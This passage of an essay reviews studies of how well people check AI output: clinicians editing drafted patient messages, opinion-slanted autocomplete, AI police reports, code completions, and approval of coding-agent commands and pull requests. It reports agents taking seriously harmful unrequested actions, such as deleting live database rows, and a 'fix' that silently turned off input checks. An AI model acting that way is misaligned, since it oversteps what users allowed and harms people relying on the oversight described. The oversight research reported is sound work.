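As with drug alerts and mammograms, the two results are compatible because the usage rate covers all drafts, while Biro's miss rate covers only the wrong ones. Clinicians can discard a draft because it is too long or gushing, or because they prefer their own wording, even if they noticed no medical error. Some drafts also go unused because the message needs no reply. At a New York health system described in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 80% of messages received no response, though the software had drafted one for each.

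Clinicians do filter out many bad drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. The used drafts had relatively fewer obvious problems, such as incomplete answers, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

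Chen and colleagues also found that subtle omissions, such as failing to escalate care or tell patients when to seek help, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts. This fits the idea that clinicians reject drafts for visible flaws and miss omissions. But the increases were about one percentage point or less, and the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two cases could account for each increase. The checker was also unreliable, exactly matching a physician's error labels on only half of 100 test messages. Biro's experiment is better evidence that doctors miss omissions when they work from a draft.

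Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts leave out an urgent warning but look as good as the rest. If clinicians use 20% of all drafts, they will use about ten of those 50. If they miss two-thirds of the omissions, about seven patients will not get the warning. If they used every draft, about 33 patients would not get it. Low adoption therefore protects many patients, but not those whose clinicians use the draft.

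That protection will probably weaken as drafts improve. At the New York system, better prompts raised usage from 12% to 20%. Most of the evidence from live use dates from 2023 and 2024 and often involves GPT-4, which current models far outperform. Newer drafts should contain fewer errors, but also fewer of the visible flaws that lead clinicians to start again.

The live systems have also saved little time. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, access to drafts increased the time spent reading messages by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent replying. Judging by the surgeons' timings, this may be because drafts save time mainly when doctors don't edit them. An employer who introduces drafting to save time may therefore end up pressing doctors to edit less.

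### How much would a doctor need to change?

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing burden without watching anyone edit. They took replies that clinicians had written without the AI's draft and used a model to match each sentence to content in the draft. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combined the two as follows:

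edit-F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A score of 1 means the draft needs no changes, and 0 means none of it is usable. The best commercial model tested scored 0.26, and the best specially trained small model scored 0.25. The paper interprets these scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

However, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when treated as a draft for another clinician, so a competent colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the AI's. The score can't measure quality alone, because it also counts legitimate differences in judgement and taste as edits.

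The estimate shows how much a doctor would have to change the draft to get the reply they would have written unaided. Doctors can stop editing much sooner, as the surgeon did with the advice about washing hair. The difference between the edits needed and the edits made would be a useful measure of how much the draft shaped the reply. To calculate it, a hospital would need to collect some replies from doctors before showing them the draft.

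### What edit counts miss

Hospitals usually have only the draft and the final message, so they compare those. One measure is edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "1 week" to "2 weeks" takes two edits but doubles how long a patient waits, while rewriting a greeting might take fifty and change nothing medically important.

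A high edit distance doesn't show that anyone checked the medical content, since some physicians in Biro's study edited drafts but left errors in them. Edits can also make a draft worse. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses an AI to classify doctors' changes to hospital discharge summaries, and the AI is told that edits may be purely stylistic, add unsupported information or introduce new errors.

Whether a doctor appears to have used the draft at all can also depend on how word overlap is measured. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies at a Dutch hospital, 529 of which clinicians had started from the draft. By a measure called BLEU-1, 302 of those 529 had less than a 10% match with the draft, which suggests that the clinicians threw nearly all of it away. But by another measure, ROUGE-1, the same 302 replies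 had a median overlap of 58%, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page. Many of the 302 had probably kept a good deal of the draft.

Neither measure would detect a draft's influence on someone who reworded it completely. In one of the Dutch examples, the draft's advice to a patient was to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The doctor replied in mostly different words and advised waiting four weeks. The doctor may have corrected the draft using independent knowledge or just adjusted its figure, and the two texts can't show which.

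### Suggestions that change opinions

Some writing assistants supply a draft in pieces by suggesting the next few words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these suggestions affect what people say. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

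People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, which suggests that some accepted suggestions for convenience. But it was still 0.20 among those who spent four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

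A follow-up survey also found a shift in people's own stated views. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants shifted views in opposite directions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, so merely having an assistant can't explain the result. The survey came soon after the writing, so the shift may not have lasted.

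Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. The assistant influenced the posts from the first sentence. If its arguments had gradually persuaded people, the effect should have grown as they wrote.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' views again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of its bias or influence. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, counting accepted suggestions would understate the AI's influence.

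The researchers also tried warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". People who are warned that the suggestions may be slanted still don't know what they would have written without them.

### Suggestions that change style

Those assistants were slanted on purpose. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested GPT-4o without instructing it to favour any culture. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email requesting leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as the food and Christmas as the festival.

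With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. The change affected style as well as subject, and some participants described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. The model's most likely next words were more typical of American writing, although it was not promoting an opinion.

The experiment also shows that an acceptance rate can understate how much of a text AI wrote. Participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, yet AI supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Many suggestions appeared briefly while people were typing and disappeared before they could consider them. People accepted fewer than six suggestions per essay on average, but the minimum length was 50 words, and six suggestions of several words each could fill half of a 50-word essay.

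Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indian participants modified suggestions in significantly more of their essays, 63.5% against 59.4%. They take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. But they reached statistical significance by resampling the same essays 100 times and treating each resample as a new observation. With only 260 AI-assisted essays, chance could easily produce a four-point difference. The evidence that the suggestions influenced Indian writing doesn't depend on this comparison.

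### Police reports without a first draft

All these researchers could study the AI's influence because they had kept its suggestions. Police departments that use AI to write reports have not always kept the AI's drafts. Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and signs it. Axon designed the product not to keep the original draft.

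Suppose a report says that a driver "became agitated", and a defence lawyer asks where the phrase came from. The officer may have written it from memory. Or the software may have written it, and the officer either agreed after thinking back or never noticed it. The signed report is the same in each case, and without the draft nobody can even tell whether the software wrote the phrase.

Omissions are also a problem. A draft based on audio will mostly cover what people said, so the officer has to remember to add details such as a nod or a hand moving towards a pocket. If the final report leaves out such a detail, a court can't tell whether the officer deleted it or the draft never included it.

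California addressed part of this problem with Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025. The law requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, and to record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Each report written with AI must say so, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true.

The officer's signature adds little evidence that the officer checked the draft. Patient messages at UC San Diego similarly stated by default that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the text. The retained draft is more useful because it shows what the officer changed. But if the officer changed nothing, the draft may have been accurate or the officer may not have read it.

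To tell these apart, an agency could have independent reviewers compare a random sample of drafts with the footage, list the errors and omissions, and count how many remain in the signed reports. The share that remain would be a wrong-advice acceptance rate for prose, which edit counts can't measure. But this works only for events the camera recorded. For anything else, the officer's memory may be the only check on the draft, and the officer may have read the draft before trying to remember.

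## Do programmers read the code completions they accept?

With inline completion, a suggestion for what comes next may appear in grey text at the cursor when a programmer pauses in the middle of a line. The suggestion can be half a line or an entire function. Pressing Tab turns it into ordinary code, while pressing Escape or typing something else makes it disappear. GitHub Copilot popularised inline completion after its launch in 2021.

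Programmers refuse most of the code completions they see, and refusing one takes no effort, unlike refusing a drafted ruling. In early 2022, Copilot's users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*). Zoominfo, a business-data company with about 400 developers, later recorded an acceptance rate of 33% for suggestions but only 20% for lines of code (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025, *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*). Developers may have preferred short suggestions or kept only part of the long ones, which still counts as acceptance. At JetBrains, which makes programming software, the acceptance rate was about 31% (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*).

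### Why vendors wanted a high rate

Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub matched 2,047 survey responses to usage logs to find a measure of Copilot's usefulness. Acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than the amount of code Copilot contributed or how much of it survived. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. That feeling is also a weak measure of actual productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers thought AI had raised their productivity by 20% when it had lowered it by 20%.

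The rate was convenient, though. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post about the same study, promoted it as the measure most strongly connected to reported productivity, and Zoominfo adopted it on GitHub's recommendation. According to LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), engineering managers also wanted to know whether anyone was using the tools they had paid for, and the rate gave them an easy way to compare products.

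A vendor can raise the acceptance rate without making the tool more useful. Ziegler and colleagues themselves warned that splitting suggestions in half would raise it. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. If the tool shows only the first half of each one, and offers the second half to those who accept the first, they might accept 54 of 127. The rate rises from 27% to 43%, although the same code ends up in the file. In trials, JetBrains hid suggestions that users seemed likely to reject, which raised its rate by between a third and a half. The share of code that came from completion appeared to fall, but the change was not statistically significant.

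GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean faster work. In an experiment in *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with a larger model than with a smaller one from the same family, yet they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the more helpful model had a higher rate.

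Managers have begun to lose interest in the acceptance rate for similar reasons. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the developer-analytics company DX, told LeadDev that the rate helped show whether the tools solved real problems, but matters less now that they clearly do. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog worried that developers would accept more suggestions just to look efficient. A manager who sets a target for acceptance rewards developers for accepting suggestions whether or not they have read them.

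### Accepting first and checking later

Even a complete record of accepted completions would not show when programmers checked the code. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers from one large organisation to spend up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each point. One of the 12 labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so later.

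Programmers have sensible reasons to accept code before judging it. Accepted code appears in colour, which makes its structure easier to see than in the plain grey of a suggestion. Copilot also often supplied code one line at a time, and some lines made no sense alone. In one example, it suggested a line that used a function called "cost" before suggesting the function itself. The programmer needed to see the function to judge the line, but had to accept the line first.

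The programmers used this label 61 times. They spent an average of 3.25 seconds checking these suggestions before accepting them, or 15.21 seconds including later checks. A few long checks pull up the higher average, and the median rose less, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Programmers also returned to some suggestions they had already checked before accepting. For those, the average rose from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

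Programmers edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted provisionally, leaving the checking for later, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The delay may not have caused the extra editing, since programmers may have postponed checking mainly when a suggestion looked incomplete. But in many cases they evidently pressed Tab to put the code where they could examine it, and made the final decision later.

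Postponing the check does matter if the programmer forgets it, because the code stays out of the file until they press Tab and then stays in unless they remove it. In the study, programmers checked code immediately after accepting it only 53% of the time. They may have checked the rest later, or never. The study's labels also didn't include accepting code with no intention of checking it. Participants could write in their own label, but few people would admit to that while a researcher was watching.

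GitHub's logs also show that programmers edit completions after accepting them. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for the average user, 64% of accepted completions were still unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. About three-quarters were at least mostly unchanged after ten minutes, so many of the edits were small. In *Lost at C* (2022), a study of 58 people writing C code, users changed details such as variable names in the AI's suggestions but did not necessarily fix the bugs.

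### Where programmers look

Eye tracking measures reading more directly than logs do. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had students build a version of Minesweeper, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner. With the partner, they took turns typing and watching. The eye tracker produced usable data for 15 of the 21 students.

| Average per word or symbol of code | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
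|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations (pauses of the eye) | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Total viewing time, milliseconds | 585 | 696 | 664 |

In Al Madi's study, students spent 12 to 16% less time looking at each piece of code when they worked with Copilot. Al Madi also saw some of them accept suggestions with little or no inspection, and suggests that automation bias may be the cause.

However, the figures compare whole sessions, and a Copilot session included code that the student had typed as well as code that Copilot suggested. A human partner may also have drawn attention to particular lines by talking about them. Students produced more code per minute with Copilot, so the same viewing time would have been spread over more code. The difference in viewing time is real, but it is weak evidence that students trusted Copilot too much.

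Later studies found the opposite pattern when checking was the main task. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 28 participants the same faulty Copilot code to check and repair, but told only half where it came from. Those who knew searched more, did better at finding and fixing errors, and reported a heavier mental workload. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), participants reviewing code put more visual effort into evaluating output and errors when Copilot helped them than when a peer did.

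Similarly, people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation caught the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job. A programmer whose task is to find bugs may look harder at AI code than at a colleague's. Someone trying to finish a game is thinking about other things when completions arrive.

### Suggestions that are wrong on purpose

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested what happens when a completion is wrong, which none of the studies above shows directly. They built Clover, a completion tool that looks and works much like Copilot but suggests only one line at a time. Clover is designed to occasionally suggest a line that conflicts with what the programmer is trying to do, such as "count--", which subtracts one from a counter, when the program needs "count++", which adds one.

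The researchers analysed data from 55 students in a first-year Java course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve a standard programming exercise. They didn't tell the students about the wrong suggestions. A student passed a check by ignoring the wrong line, and failed by accepting it, with Tab or by typing it out, unless they changed or deleted it immediately afterward.

The average student accepted about 18 suggestions without changing them, accepted another 18 but changed them immediately, and ignored 36. Students varied widely, and ten never accepted a suggestion with Tab and left it unchanged. Students with higher Tab rates tended to fail a larger share of the checks. The correlation was 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that Tab rate and failure rate ranked the students in the same order.

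Part of this correlation is automatic. Programmers who don't read the suggestions will fail every check if they accept everything and pass every check if they ignore everything. The wrong suggestions also count towards the Tab rate, so accepting one with Tab raises both that rate and the number of failed checks.

Students who accepted suggestions more often let more errors through. This correlation isn't entirely automatic, because students who read everything and accepted only good suggestions would have passed every check however often they pressed Tab. But it doesn't show that frequent accepters examined each suggestion less carefully. Testing that would require comparing each student's acceptance rates for wrong and ordinary suggestions. The correlation also doesn't measure how common failure was, since it could be 0.73 whether students failed 5% or 50% of the checks on average.

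Students who took longer to respond to suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 students, could plausibly be due to chance. Response time ran from a suggestion's appearance to the student's next action and averaged 12.2 seconds. That is a long time to read one line, so students probably spent some of it thinking about other things.

The checks also have the problem that Mozannar and colleagues identified, because a student who accepted "count--", ran the program, saw the wrong total and fixed the line a few minutes later still failed the check. Failing checks correlated only weakly (−0.17) with how many tests a student's finished program passed. One reason may be that many students corrected the errors later, but the exercise was also a crude measure of success, since most programs either worked completely or barely worked.

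### What programmers say they do

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, who regularly use AI to write code. 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

These answers are self-reports about AI-generated code in general, including long blocks from chatbots and coding agents. People may well read a one-line completion more carefully than 300 lines from an agent, or they may not count a glance at a single line as reading. About one in nine respondents with less than eight years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with more, so a survey with a larger share of experienced programmers would probably have produced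 a much higher overall figure.

In the survey, 73.3% said they checked AI code by running it and looking at the output. Running code before reading it can be reasonable, because a crash reveals an error faster than most people could find it by reading. A draft ruling can't be tested this way. But running code doesn't expose a fault if the output is still right. One respondent described an AI fix that had silently turned off a program's checks on user input.

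Programmers can miss bugs even when they read the code. All but one of the 116 respondents had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, including at least 28 of the 29 who said they read every line. Accepting a wrong suggestion therefore doesn't prove that the programmer failed to examine it.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 other developers build a small application with AI, then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written or deliberately read the relevant code went straight to it, while three could not find it. This is better evidence than the survey provides that some developers keep code they haven't understood, but it comes from a few people who mostly worked with agents or chatbots.

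### How much code goes unexamined?

In Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers accepted about 350 completions and postponed checking up to 61 of them. They did not check about 29 of those immediately afterwards, which suggests that roughly 8% of accepted completions went unexamined. The true share could be lower, because programmers may have checked some of the 29 later. It could also be higher, because they may have labelled a quick glance as checking, and they knew a researcher would see the recording. The study covered only 21 programmers using a 2022 version of Copilot, so it is better evidence that programmers accept some completions unexamined than of how common this is today.

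Programmers reject about two-thirds of completions, change many of the rest, and can find further errors by running the code, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that they generally accept completions unread. It does show that some people accept some completions without checking them promptly, and that wrong ones get through. No study cited here measures how many wrong completions professionals leave in finished code during ordinary work.

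Security flaws are the most worrying case, because insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it. The results of *Lost at C* are somewhat reassuring, since participants did not produce more severe security bugs with AI help. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), a laboratory study with ten developers in each group, participants accepted planted insecure code less often when a tool suggested it as a completion than when a tool generated whole pieces of code. This may be because short suggestions are easier to inspect.

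GitHub now also offers next edit suggestions, which predict the next change a programmer will want to make to existing code. In a survey reported in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of respondents said they had seen insecure suggestions of this kind. Neither security training nor years of experience seemed enough on its own for programmers to recognise them reliably. The survey can't count the most important cases, the insecure suggestions that people accepted without noticing.

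A company could count the wrong completions that programmers miss by planting some in a test project and checking which remain in the submitted work. Counting at submission would give programmers credit for errors they fixed after accepting a completion. Some of the planted errors should be ones that running the program won't reveal, since catching those depends most on reading the code.

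## Does human approval check what coding agents do?

A programmer can usually read a code completion at a glance, but a coding agent produces far more output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take roughly ten minutes to read.

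People usually check a coding agent's work at two points. The first is a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, such as running a command that deletes a folder, before the agent takes it. These prompts interrupt the work, and a person may see fifty in a day. The second is a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging it into a project. It comes at the end and shows all the changes together, often to someone who wasn't there when the agent made them.

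### Prompts and plans

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users may well click through reflexively, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate can't show this because most commands are harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, so even someone who studied every prompt might approve nearly all of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agent had started proposing better commands.

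The 97% also leaves out every prompt that users had switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned on a mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Many users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and some of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can run other commands.

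Users object much more often when the agent shows them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. They have more reasons to reject a plan because it can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous. They can also compare it with what they know the software is supposed to do, whereas judging a command may require knowing what is in a folder or how an unfamiliar program behaves. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, users have real authority where they have the information.

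The 39% shows that people read many plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they approve or how much the agent influences which plans they like. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested an agent's influence on similar choices in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty professional analysts used a coding agent to analyse data and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this and chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

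If the agent had favoured the other option, the analysts would presumably have chosen that one 86% of the time too, so the coin flip determined at least 72% of these decisions (86% minus 14%). Both options were reasonable and the agent argued for them honestly, so following it was not a mistake. But more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Someone who rejects 40% of an agent's plans may still let the agent make most of the choices in the plans they approve.

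### One dangerous command

The August article by Anthropic also describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

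Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous prompt, a wrong-advice acceptance rate of 86.4%. They may have had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they were four to five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. That would give a d′ of about 0.8, where zero means no such ability.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This difference looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to something they see repeatedly without consequence. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

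Fatigue during the session also explains very little of the overall result. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through. Most testers were evidently not reading closely even at the beginning.

They may not have had much reason to. They were working in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose. A programmer who would never let an agent wipe her own computer might not care what happens to a test machine, and she might reasonably assume that the researchers had made it safe. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly. These factors would make human review look worse than it is. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than a command chosen for being clearly dangerous.

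Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was using the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Simon Willison, an independent programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, still agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely. He also points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

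Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real work. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The rate was 2.4% in sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. The 6.3% is also a share of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

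The 13.6% rate is therefore a poor forecast for programmers working on their own projects. But even if they rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users rely on prompts less. Anthropic found in February that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

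Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the ten-level scale of automation, experienced users have moved from approving actions to vetoing them.

This is plausible, but some of the increase would happen without any extra vigilance. Users can refuse a command at the prompt, but when there is no prompt, they can only stop it by interrupting. The published figures also don't show whether people interrupt more in the sessions they approve automatically. And the comparison is between users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up since late September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, so they were probably unusual from the beginning.

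Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Whether a person can effectively watch an agent also depends on how long it runs. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. In early 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a display. For customers' agents outside Claude Code, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

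### Does automating approval end a pretence?

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If people were already approving nearly everything, the change could be a more honest arrangement, but it could also be the last step in handing the decision to the software.

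For single commands, people seem to have already handed over the decision. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding a tester's approval to the check would have raised the total from 937 to 943 but required a prompt for every action. People who had already set their sessions to start with prompts off keep that setting unless they choose to switch, which would take them from no check to some check.

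The old practice of having users approve commands also made it too easy to blame them. If an agent deleted a database, the log would record that a person had approved the command, even if it was the eightieth prompt that afternoon and looked like all the others. When an automated check lets the command through, it is much clearer that the check failed.

Still, the change completes the delegation, because a user who would have refused a command can now stop it only if she happens to be watching. The prompts also gave her a rough idea of what the agent was doing, and without them she may find it harder to tell when to interrupt. The company that supplies the agent now also supplies the check on it, so if the agent and the check both misinterpret an instruction, the error could go unnoticed.

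Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, but people in one study caught only about one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes more sense if a programmer reviewing a few commands on a system she is responsible for does much better than a tester clicking through dozens on someone else's. That seems likely, but the study didn't test it. If people no longer approve each command, more depends on their reviewing the finished code.

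### Who reviews an agent's pull request?

On GitHub, where many programmers share code, a reviewer can comment on a pull request, ask for changes or approve it. Someone with authority over the project then merges or closes it. Much of this happens in public, so researchers can study what reviewers do in ordinary work.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular projects in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). About 84% had no recorded human review, including 61% with no recorded review at all and 23% with reviews only from AI agents.

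That sounds like a collapse of oversight until one looks at pull requests written by people. In projects that had both kinds, Duma and colleagues found the following:

| | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review of any kind | 29% | 35% |
| Some recorded human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these shared projects, people reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's. The 84% is so high mainly because of the remaining projects, where only about 10% of the agents' pull requests had any recorded human review.

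Even when review rates are equal, the amount of human attention can differ. If nobody reviews a pull request that a person wrote, its author has normally still thought about the code, whereas an agent's unreviewed pull request may not have been read by any human. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read the code carefully or may just have seen a red warning.

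### How definitions reverse the result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, reads the resulting pull request line by line, then approves and merges it without commenting. Duma and colleagues would count it as unreviewed, as they do every pull request without comments, while a study that counts approvals would record a human review. Neither result would change if the developer had approved the code without opening it.

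It is also unclear whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer. She didn't write the code, so she can look at it with some distance, but she asked for it and wants it merged, which makes her a kind of author too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a Carnegie Mellon study by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author.

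It makes sense to count the person who prompted the agent as a reviewer when asking whether any human examined the code, but not when asking whether the project had a second opinion. A company that requires a colleague to review every change would lose that protection if it let the person who prompted the agent do the review.

Even for human-written code, where review is more familiar, estimates of how often pull requests get no human review differ by a factor of about five. Duma and colleagues found no recorded human review for 69% of people's pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues put the share of merged ones without human review at about 14%. The two studies used different collections of projects, and one looked only at merged code. A single percentage for agents therefore means little without a definition of what it measures.

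### Are reviewers becoming more lenient?

Agarwal and colleagues also found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. Projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then started treating it like anyone else's.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Habituation at the Gate*, which followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. With reviews ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews,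 from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages the extremes with the reviews in between.

These approval rates are low partly because reviewers can leave comments without giving a verdict. Reviewers formally requested changes in 11.2% of the earliest reviews and 5.6% of the latest. 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving and inspected the code less. The code may instead have improved, since the companies behind the agents updated them during those months. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had improved. They found that the typical pull request did not get smaller and that approval of people's pull requests fell over the same period. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general,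 but it would also be expected if the agents were getting better.

They use the fall in comments to distinguish between the explanations, arguing that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But comments mostly measure the problems that reviewers report, and someone who reads every line of faultless code may write nothing. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers checked it as carefully as before.

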